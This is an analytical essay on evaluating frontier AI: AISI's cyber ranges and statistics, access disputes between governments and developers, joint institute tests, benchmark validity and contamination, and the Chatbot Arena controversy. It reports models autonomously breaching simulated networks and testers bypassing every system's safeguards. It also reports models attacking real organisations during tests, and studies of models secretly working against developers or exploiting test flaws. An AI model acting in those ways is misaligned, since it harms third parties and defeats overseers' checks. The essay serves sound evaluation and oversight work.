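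AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model can attack without harming anyone. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

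By the same rough arithmetic as for a ten-step task, a model facing 32 steps would need a 96.3% success rate on each step to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%. The average number of steps is therefore useful alongside the count of finished runs.

The range was easier to attack than many real networks because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but that the test couldn't show how it would perform against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck on the site's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

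AISI published these results and limitations on its blog. It advised organisations to install security updates, control who can log in and keep thorough logs, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. AISI did not say in the post whether Anthropic should release the model.

AISI then got a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI took this as a sign that a model's capabilities can jump without a new release.

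### What ten runs can establish

The rise from 3 to 6 looks like a doubling, but chance could easily have produced it. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows how easily. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded. Suppose the two versions were equally good, so that the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs. The number of ways for the earlier version to get k of them is

C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k),

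where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Altogether there are C(20, 9) = 167,960 ways.

| How the nine successes split | Number of ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 105,840 | 0.630 |
| 3 and 6 | 50,400 | 0.300 |
| 2 and 7 | 10,800 | 0.064 |
| 1 and 8 | 900 | 0.005 |
| 0 and 9 | 20 | 0.0001 |

Each row counts the split in both directions. The last four rows add up to about 0.37, so there is about a 37% chance that two equally good versions would differ by at least this much. Researchers usually want this probability, called the p-value, to be below 0.05. With 3 successes for the earlier version, the later one would have needed 9 out of 10 to meet that threshold, since 8 gives a p-value of 0.07. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need nearly 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

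None of this shows that the versions were equally good. The newer one also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one never did, and that makes a real improvement more likely. But this evidence is also weak, because the p-value for the comparison is 0.21 if the older version also had ten attempts.

Ten runs are enough to tell whether a model can do the task at all, since completing it once shows that it can. For a government deciding whether to warn businesses, that may be the more important question.

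AISI's broader claim that hacking ability is growing quickly is based on another measure, the time horizon. AISI gives models hacking tasks, notes how long each would take a human expert, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, equivalent to growing nearly sixfold a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

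The trend doesn't depend on any single model, because leaving one out changes the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, few people have been timed on them, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had already limited the text each model could process to 2.5 million tokens per task, because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a time horizon.

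### A harder range

After the Mythos Preview test, AISI said that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate office, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and security software on each machine. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find.

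In the task described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a model started on a computer connected to the network, without any login details, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator. AISI told it nothing else. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

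On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had breached a simulated network on their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and that a technical fault unrelated to the test interrupted the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol is clear, since even if Sol had been run only twice, the p-value would be about 0.01.

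The "five hours" in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 each, 50 runs would cost about $8,400, so AISI could afford the larger samples its comparisons need, at least for some models.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, more money or human help might improve them. The results are a floor for this network, but the models might not do as well against a guarded company. No security staff were watching the network, and AISI had switched off an important Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and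 skip part of the intended attack. The models lacked the safeguards that the public versions have. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, though he still called it a significant step up.

AISI also has to keep the models it tests from affecting the outside world. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, August 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests.

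The more lasting difficulty is that tests become too easy as models improve. AISI said it had meant Zero Energy to remain a challenge for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. It warned that at this pace, models might be able to solve new ranges before AISI has finished building them. A range that every model solves can't show whether one model is more dangerous than another.

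### Powers, money and publication

Britain's government institute is the best funded. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which would make it roughly $80 million a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing skilled technical staff into government even though it pays less than the companies. They also say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect.

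AISI also publishes a good deal, including the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government said the trends report would be published regularly. AISI reported that testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

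The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. A presidential order asks developers to submit new models for review but doesn't require it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

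CAISSI gets $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November carried by ABC News. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of the parent institute has also been acting director since then. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

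Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or hold back findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but as long as CAISSI doesn't publish its findings, outsiders will have trouble telling whether anyone has changed them.

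Unlike the other two, the European Union's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models itself, which it gained under the EU's AI Act in August 2026. To use this power well, it needs people who can run difficult tests. There is some evidence that it has them, since its staff ran hacking tests in an international exercise in July 2025. In an earlier one that February, they had contributed only to discussion and analysis.

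Different bodies therefore hold the legal power, the money and the influence over developers. CAISI has a small budget and cannot compel testing. But the leading developers are American companies, and in 2026 the White House showed that a request could be enough to decide who saw their models.

### Washington asks to go first

Access had been getting more restricted for some months. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

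Jones (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that the company had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without the institute's testing, the first time it had done so. Anthropic said the model was available only to some American organisations.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

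The American official described this as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that month that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the Americans had finished with Astra first, or the policy wasn't applied to every model.

There is a case for the American position, because if a new model can find weaknesses in government networks, it makes sense to look for them before more people have the model. But the request would also have made AISI, which publishes its findings, wait until after a government whose own testing centre had stopped publishing. British businesses and American ones that rely on AISI's public reports would have had to wait for warnings.

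The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Neither the companies nor the president's spokespeople immediately commented. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he says a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

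Access was interrupted for longer than the 17 days Cavanaugh and Camilleri give, which is the time between the first press report of the request and the first report of its reversal. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, 15 days before Politico's story. Narayan said AISI would be able to test "the latest generation of models", which may or may not include Mythos 5.1. By December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least OpenAI was still cooperating.

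If AISI lost its early access again, it could still test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but it would learn about new capabilities later. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. By then, a warning may be too late to do much good.

### Who runs the models in joint tests

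Countries without the money for a large institute can share the work. Ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes are recorded as taking part in three joint exercises. In November 2024 the United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot using Meta's Llama 3.1. In February 2025 the network tested two open-weight models in ten languages and also ran hacking tests. In July 2025 it tested AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

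*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each institute did. It contains 29 records, because the United States took no part in the third exercise. The table shows which institutes led each exercise, or a part of it, and which have a documented model run.

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
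| Australia | Not named | Ran models | Ran models |
| Canada | Not named | No runs recorded | No runs recorded |
| EU AI Office | Not named | No runs recorded | Ran models |
| France | Not named | No runs recorded | Ran models |
| Japan | Not named | Led and ran models | No runs recorded |
| Kenya | Not named | No runs recorded | No runs recorded |
| Korea | Not named | No runs recorded | Ran models |
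| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | No runs recorded | Did not take part |

Every institute that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in it. Among the others, Australia ran its own tests twice, and France, Korea and the EU AI Office each did so once. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs.

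#### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority means controlling the resources a test needs, such as computing power, data, money and access to the models. An institute can have either one without the other.

| | Controls what the test runs on | Doesn't control it |
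|---|---|---|
| Designs the test | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| Doesn't design it | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

In the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated the test material into Kiswahili and checked the results. Apart from the leaders, only France's institute also wrote new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own methods. The reports do not show that Kenya could have rerun the test, for example when a new model came out.

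Adan and colleagues therefore divide design authority further. Kenya contributed content (tasks and a language), but other institutes decided the scoring and set the framework that defined harm. Adan and colleagues class this as extractive collaboration because Kenya had authority over only part of the design and had none of the infrastructure.

The study also covers 12 African projects that evaluated AI or reviewed such evaluations, and these suggest why infrastructure matters. Teams that designed their own test but relied on credits from companies such as OpenAI and Google could publish freely, though they risked having to stop when the credits ran out. Only two projects reached what the study calls high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda had a grant and used about 20 hours on powerful chips. A South African team that studied the sentiment of tweets used university computers and paid for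 some cloud services. So control doesn't always require a large budget, although neither project tested a leading model for dangerous capabilities.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. In the cases, however, no team with design authority alone got beyond partial independence.

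Control over the scoring could affect the results too. In the third exercise, language models did much of the marking, and they disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of risk. India had no institute in the exercise, and Kenya didn't control the scoring. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the tools, though they don't claim that this caused the errors. The second exercise fits this pattern less well. Its automatic scorer did worst on Japanese, disagreeing with people 18.9% of the time, although Japan had helped to lead the exercise and ran its own tests.

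#### What the documents can't settle

The study relies on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. An institute may have run a model even if the report doesn't mention it. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so the other seven records for that exercise are blank, and the finding about Kenya and Canada is based on only two of the three exercises.

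Documents also can't show whether an institute wanted a bigger role. Canada is rich, but its role was similar to Kenya's. It translated and checked material in Cantonese and Farsi and helped to analyse the hacking tests. Adan and colleagues argue from this that national wealth alone doesn't explain who runs the models. They accept that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have specialised by agreement. "Extractive" is a strong word for an arrangement that both sides may have chosen and that credited Kenyan staff as co-authors.

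A shared platform also makes scores easier to compare. If one institute tests every language with the same settings, differences in the scores are less likely to come from differences in procedure. The drawbacks are that no other institute learns to run the test, and that a mistake in the lead institute's method affects every country's results. To guard against such mistakes in the second exercise, Australia independently repeated some tests in Mandarin Chinese, which checked the common procedure without replacing it.

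Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one part of an exercise, get direct access to the models and be free to keep using the tools it helps build. For open-weight models, like those in the first two exercises, institutes could do most of this with enough money for computing and staff. The recommendations are harder to follow for closed models, because developers would have to trust all ten institutes with access, and in 2026 even the best-funded institute had trouble keeping its access.

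## What companies, non-profits and universities each evaluate

Each organisation outside government chooses for itself what to test, usually a subject that suits its staff and the access it can get. By 2026, these choices had produced a rough division of labour.

Developers test their own models before release, mainly for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and publish some of the results in a "system card" or "model card". Several smaller organisations each focus on one kind of danger. METR measures autonomy, or how much a model can do without human help. Apollo Research, based in London, studies deception. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, tests what models know about biology. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, looks for behaviour that a model's developers didn't expect. Universities do much of the research on bias and other social effects, and also study how good the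 tests are. Commercial firms test how well models perform workplace tasks, often for customers deciding what to buy.

| Who | Subject | Typical method | Access needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Tests during training and before release | Full access to their own models | System card |
| METR | Autonomy | Tasks that researchers have timed people doing | Ability to run the model with tools | Time horizons and risk reports |
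| Apollo Research | Deception | Situations in which a model could gain by deceiving people | Unreleased models, ideally with their reasoning | Reports to the developer and the public |
| SecureBio | Biology | Expert-written questions on laboratory work | Black-box, ideally without refusals | Scores compared with experts' |
| Transluce | Unexpected behaviour | Automated searches for odd or harmful responses | Black-box or white-box | Research papers and tools |
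| Universities | Bias, social effects, validity of tests | Comparing many released models on public data | Black-box, or downloadable parameters | Papers and datasets |
| Commercial firms | Performance at work | Tasks taken from a profession or a client's business | An API or the client's own product | Leaderboards and private reports |

In practice the subjects overlap. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what four outside bodies agreed to do inside OpenAI in late 2026. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during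 training. All four assignments are about whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and none covers bias, privacy or working conditions.

### What developers report and what outsiders add

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' own reports with outside evaluations on seven social harms. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, and developers produced 17. In the other 20, developers tested both their own and rival models.

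The team scored each report from 0 to 3 on each harm. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague remark such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result without much explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test. The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a report on a badly designed test could still get a 3.

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but these averages exaggerate the difference. The team found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each harm and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A developer that didn't evaluate privacy therefore got a zero, while a university that didn't evaluate it was left out of the sample. The 0.77 seems to include what developers published after release, because the 186 release reports alone average 0.56.

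The averages in this table are worked out from the quarterly figures for those 186 reports.

| Harm | Developers' average at release (0 to 3) | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or otherwise sensitive content | 0.91 | Often thorough |
| Worse performance for some groups | 0.72 | Often thorough |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | Often thorough |
| Energy use and emissions | 0.66 | Need figures from the developer |
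| Financial cost | 0.54 | Need figures from the developer |
| Privacy | 0.28 | Reliable methods are scarce |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 0.12 | Almost none |

Developers and outside evaluators both neglect the people who label training data and screen out disturbing material. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned their working conditions. Outside evaluators spend most of their effort on American models, followed by Chinese ones, and much less on models from other countries.

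Developers' reporting on energy and emissions fell from an average of 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The 2022 figure is based on only 17 reports, and the mix of developers has changed, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but only vague remarks for its most recent release in the sample. The trend for bias is less steady, since the average rose again in the last quarter covered.

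Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations by METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute because those covered other subjects, such as biological weapons. The study therefore can't show whether outsiders also give more detail than developers about dangerous capabilities. Some members of the team disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

### Incentives, access or skill

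These gaps may exist because developers have little reason to report harms, because outsiders can't get the necessary information, or because nobody knows how to do the tests. The team interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers, and their answers support all three explanations to some extent. The scores help show where each one applies.

Incentives are the best explanation for the decline in environmental reporting. Developers can measure much of their own energy use, and several used to publish it, so they had the information and the skill. Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 on this subject, while Anthropic scored zero. One company interviewee said "the environment has become a touchy subject", and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are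 required by law. That would also explain why offensive content gets the most attention, since a chatbot that insults people embarrasses the company that made it.

Commercial motives don't explain everything, since developers that aren't businesses don't report much more. Universities averaged 0.77 across the seven harms, compared with 0.56 for both non-profits and industry and 0.36 for government developers. Non-profits reported more than companies about the environment, but an interviewee suggested that they lack the resources to evaluate widely.

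Outsiders leave things out of their evaluations mostly because they lack access. A researcher can test for bias by sending a model thousands of prompts, but can't find out that way how many people labelled its data, in which countries, or what they earned. Developers lack some information too. Some firms that rent out computing power won't tell customers exactly where the data centre is, which makes the environmental impact harder to work out.

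Skill seems to matter most for privacy and working conditions, where good methods are scarce and take a long time to design. Lack of skill is a weaker excuse for saying nothing about bias. Outside researchers have published many bias evaluations, although one interviewee said that none exist because bias depends so much on context. Even on privacy, Google averaged 1.27 and Anthropic 0.11, and a difference in their researchers' skill probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

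### Tests that measure something else

A detailed report isn't much use if the test doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. A team of 42 researchers reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that many lacked scientific rigour, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). One of their examples, described by The Decoder, is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems intended to test mathematical reasoning. A model also has to understand the wording of each problem, and the score doesn't separate the two skills.

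Researchers can check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models. Two tests of bias should rank models in a similar order, which psychologists call convergent validity. A test of bias should agree less with a test of reasoning, which they call discriminant validity.

| Model | Rank on bias test X | Rank on a reasoning test | Rank on bias test Y |
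|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Bias test X has a correlation of 0.9 with the reasoning test and −0.3 with the other bias test, so X may be a reasoning test with the wrong label.

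*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It appears to be the research behind Stanford HAI's September 2026 article on faulty tests. The researchers compared each benchmark with groups of benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing, because any single benchmark used for comparison might itself be faulty. They found that accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

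Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), which introduces a method for auditing benchmarks one question at a time, describes a question from the bias benchmark BBQ about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber. The question tests for prejudice about age, but the model also has to keep track of who did what and stick to the evidence. A developer whose model gets better at reasoning could therefore report progress on bias even though the model's prejudices haven't changed.

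Correlations alone can't show whether the tests are sound. Scores on sound tests of reasoning and bias could still rise together if the companies that build the best reasoning models also work hardest on reducing bias. Bias tests may also disagree with each other because "bias" covers several different faults, and a model can have one without another.

People can also use a good test to support a claim it doesn't justify. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) tell policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions. A high score shows that a model can answer such questions, but people often use it to support much broader claims about reasoning. The same problem applies to tests of dangerous capabilities, since a model could do fairly well on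 the biology exam used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments just by picking the longest answers.

### When the answers leak

Benchmark questions often end up on the internet, and from there in training data. Suppose that a share c of the questions has leaked, that the model has memorised all of those answers, and that it gets a share p of the others right. Its score is then

c + (1 − c)p.

A model that can answer 55% of the questions without having seen them will score 68.5% if 30% of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. It will then rank above a better model that has seen none of the questions and scores 65%.

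Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that researchers have found leaked material in widely used sets of tests, and that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. They recommend keeping some questions secret, replacing questions every month, or generating new ones for each test run. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the report, which people checked and the RAND Corporation published.

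When an evaluator keeps its test questions secret, outsiders have a harder time finding mistakes in them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on private evaluators such as Scale AI, which runs its own leaderboards and hides some or all of its testing process. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator, which is harder when it has financial ties to a developer. OpenAI, for example, funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

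### Llama 4 and the special version

A developer can also get a misleading score by entering a different model from the one it releases. The best-known case involved Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, the organisation that ran it, turned the votes into a ranking. (The organisation is now called Arena.)

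Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. According to a reader's comment on the newsletter thezvi, Meta's announcement gave Llama 4 Maverick a score of 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". The model that people could download was different. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests between models and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

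That version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The fall in rank may exaggerate the difference in score, because models on the leaderboard are often separated by very small margins. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving Meta on bad terms, but his account fits what LMArena had already found.

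Meta had mentioned the experimental version, so this wasn't a complete deception. But most people who saw the score would have assumed they could use the model that earned it. With a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer might instead be tempted to submit the version that looks least capable.

### The argument over the Arena

Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the problem went well beyond Llama 4. They examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models, and found 27 unnamed variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, but none from any university. A company could test many variants and publish only the best score.

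Both lead authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard, although the team also included researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT. Arena's organisers, who had their own reputation to protect, disputed most of the findings in a published reply.

#### How much choosing the best variant helps

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for estimating players' strength from the results of their matches. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

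1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their scores. The two sides quoted very different figures for what a company could gain, and the formula shows what those figures mean in practice.

| Gap in score | Chance that the higher-scoring model wins | Where the gap comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 51.6% | Arena's estimate of the gain from testing 50 variants |
| 17 | 52.4% | Two identical copies of a Cohere model |
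| 38 | 55.4% | Two different versions of another Cohere model |
| 50 | 57.1% | Singh's simulation with 20 variants |
| 100 | 64.0% | Singh's simulation with 10 variants |

Singh's last two figures are inconsistent, since testing more variants should produce a larger gain. The paper gives one in its summary of findings and the other in the main text. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between variants, and that amount is the main reason the estimates are so far apart. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of 10 averages about 1.5s above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9s and the best of 50 about 2.2s. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants therefore requires s to be about 65, while Arena's 11 points from 50 variants requires only about 5.

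Scores vary because of luck in the voting and real differences between the variants. After 3,000 votes, luck alone gives a score a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Arena's estimate is close to that, which suggests it measures little besides the effect of luck. Arena is right that this advantage fades as people cast new votes.

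If a company makes 27 variants and keeps the one that voters like most, any real advantage that variant has over the others will last. Arena thinks this is good, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply that such a model may be good only at winning votes on the Arena. Meta had tuned a version of Llama 4 to win those votes, which supports their worry.

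Singh's team also ran two experiments on the live site. In the first, they submitted the same Cohere model twice, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly answered that the margins of error overlapped, as they should for identical models, but a company allowed to choose between the scores could still publish the higher one and move up four places. In the second experiment, two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Those margins overlap as well, so some of the difference could be luck.

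#### Who gets the data

Companies also learn what Arena users ask, and can train on those questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena responded that open models had received 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh's team counted open-weight models such as Llama separately, at 29.7%. Together, the two groups received 38.6%.

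To find out how much Arena data helps, the team varied its share of a model's training mixture from none to 70%. The model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model rather than human voters. Singh's team cites a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically on this kind of question. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can be fitted to a test than of the size of the effect on the Arena itself.

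Arena also denied having a secret policy, and an earlier public version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, does mention testing unreleased models with developers. But Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which implies that the old wording was unclear. LMArena (2025) did so in the rules it published in September. It also said it would label a score preliminary until the released model had collected enough new votes, and promised a public list of retired models. Singh's team had asked for two stronger measures, a fixed limit on variants and publication of every score. LMArena adopted neither, and developers could still withdraw a variant before release.

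### Who looks for everyday harms

Dividing subjects among institutions has clear advantages. Writing a good virology test takes virologists, and an institution that tried to test everything would probably do most of it worse. Specialists also make up for each other's omissions. In Reuel's comparison, outsiders publish detailed work on bias that developers leave out.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue that independent testing concentrates on the most advanced models and on catastrophic risks, and neglects what happens when ordinary organisations use AI. Their example is a model that screens job applicants in one company and drafts emails in another. Perhaps only the first use needs an independent test, and testing the model by itself won't show which applicants the finished system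 rejects. They also say a result should apply only to the version and setting tested.

The law is developing in a similar way. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, but these will cover catastrophic risks. An employer that buys a screening tool could test it for unfairness, but Kalkar and colleagues note that developers rarely give such buyers the information they need. All four work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could gain from wider demand for testing, though that doesn't make their example less realistic.

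Some researchers do study everyday harms. Most of the 211 outside sources in Reuel's comparison deal with subjects like bias and offensive content, and in October 2026 Stanford HAI published an account of three years spent making medical benchmarks harder and more realistic. But Reuel's study deliberately covers foundation models before anyone builds them into a product, and a medical benchmark can't show how one hospital's staff will use the software.

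Commercial firms are the most likely to test a finished product where people use it. But their client is usually the company that sells or buys the software, which may care more about whether it saves time than whether it treats people unfairly. A job applicant rejected by the software will probably never see the test results. Catastrophic risks have attracted specialists partly because developers and governments fear them too. Everyday harms could also have specialists, but someone other than the seller or buyer would probably have to fund their work.

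## What outside researchers may see and publish

The developer of a foundation model usually decides how much access outside testers get. Governments in Britain and the United States also depend on developers' goodwill for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. Because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way of describing types and levels of access.

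### From public use to staff interviews

At the lowest level of access, anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for something dangerous and record the answer. This can show that a product gives harmful help, or that several products fail on the same request. But the user can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it, and the company may suddenly replace the model.

Black-box access through an API gives researchers more control. They can usually pick a particular version, write the instructions that come before each question and send thousands of inputs. This lets them measure how often the model fails, and whether a suspected derivative fails on the same inputs as the original. If the developer also sells fine-tuning, they can study it as one source of harmful behaviour, as Betley's team did by training GPT-4o on insecure code. They can't trace a dangerous fact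 to the pre-training documents it came from.

Developers sometimes give outside testers more than black-box access. For a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A version that doesn't refuse can reveal skills that refusals would hide, and the reasoning can show that a model got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

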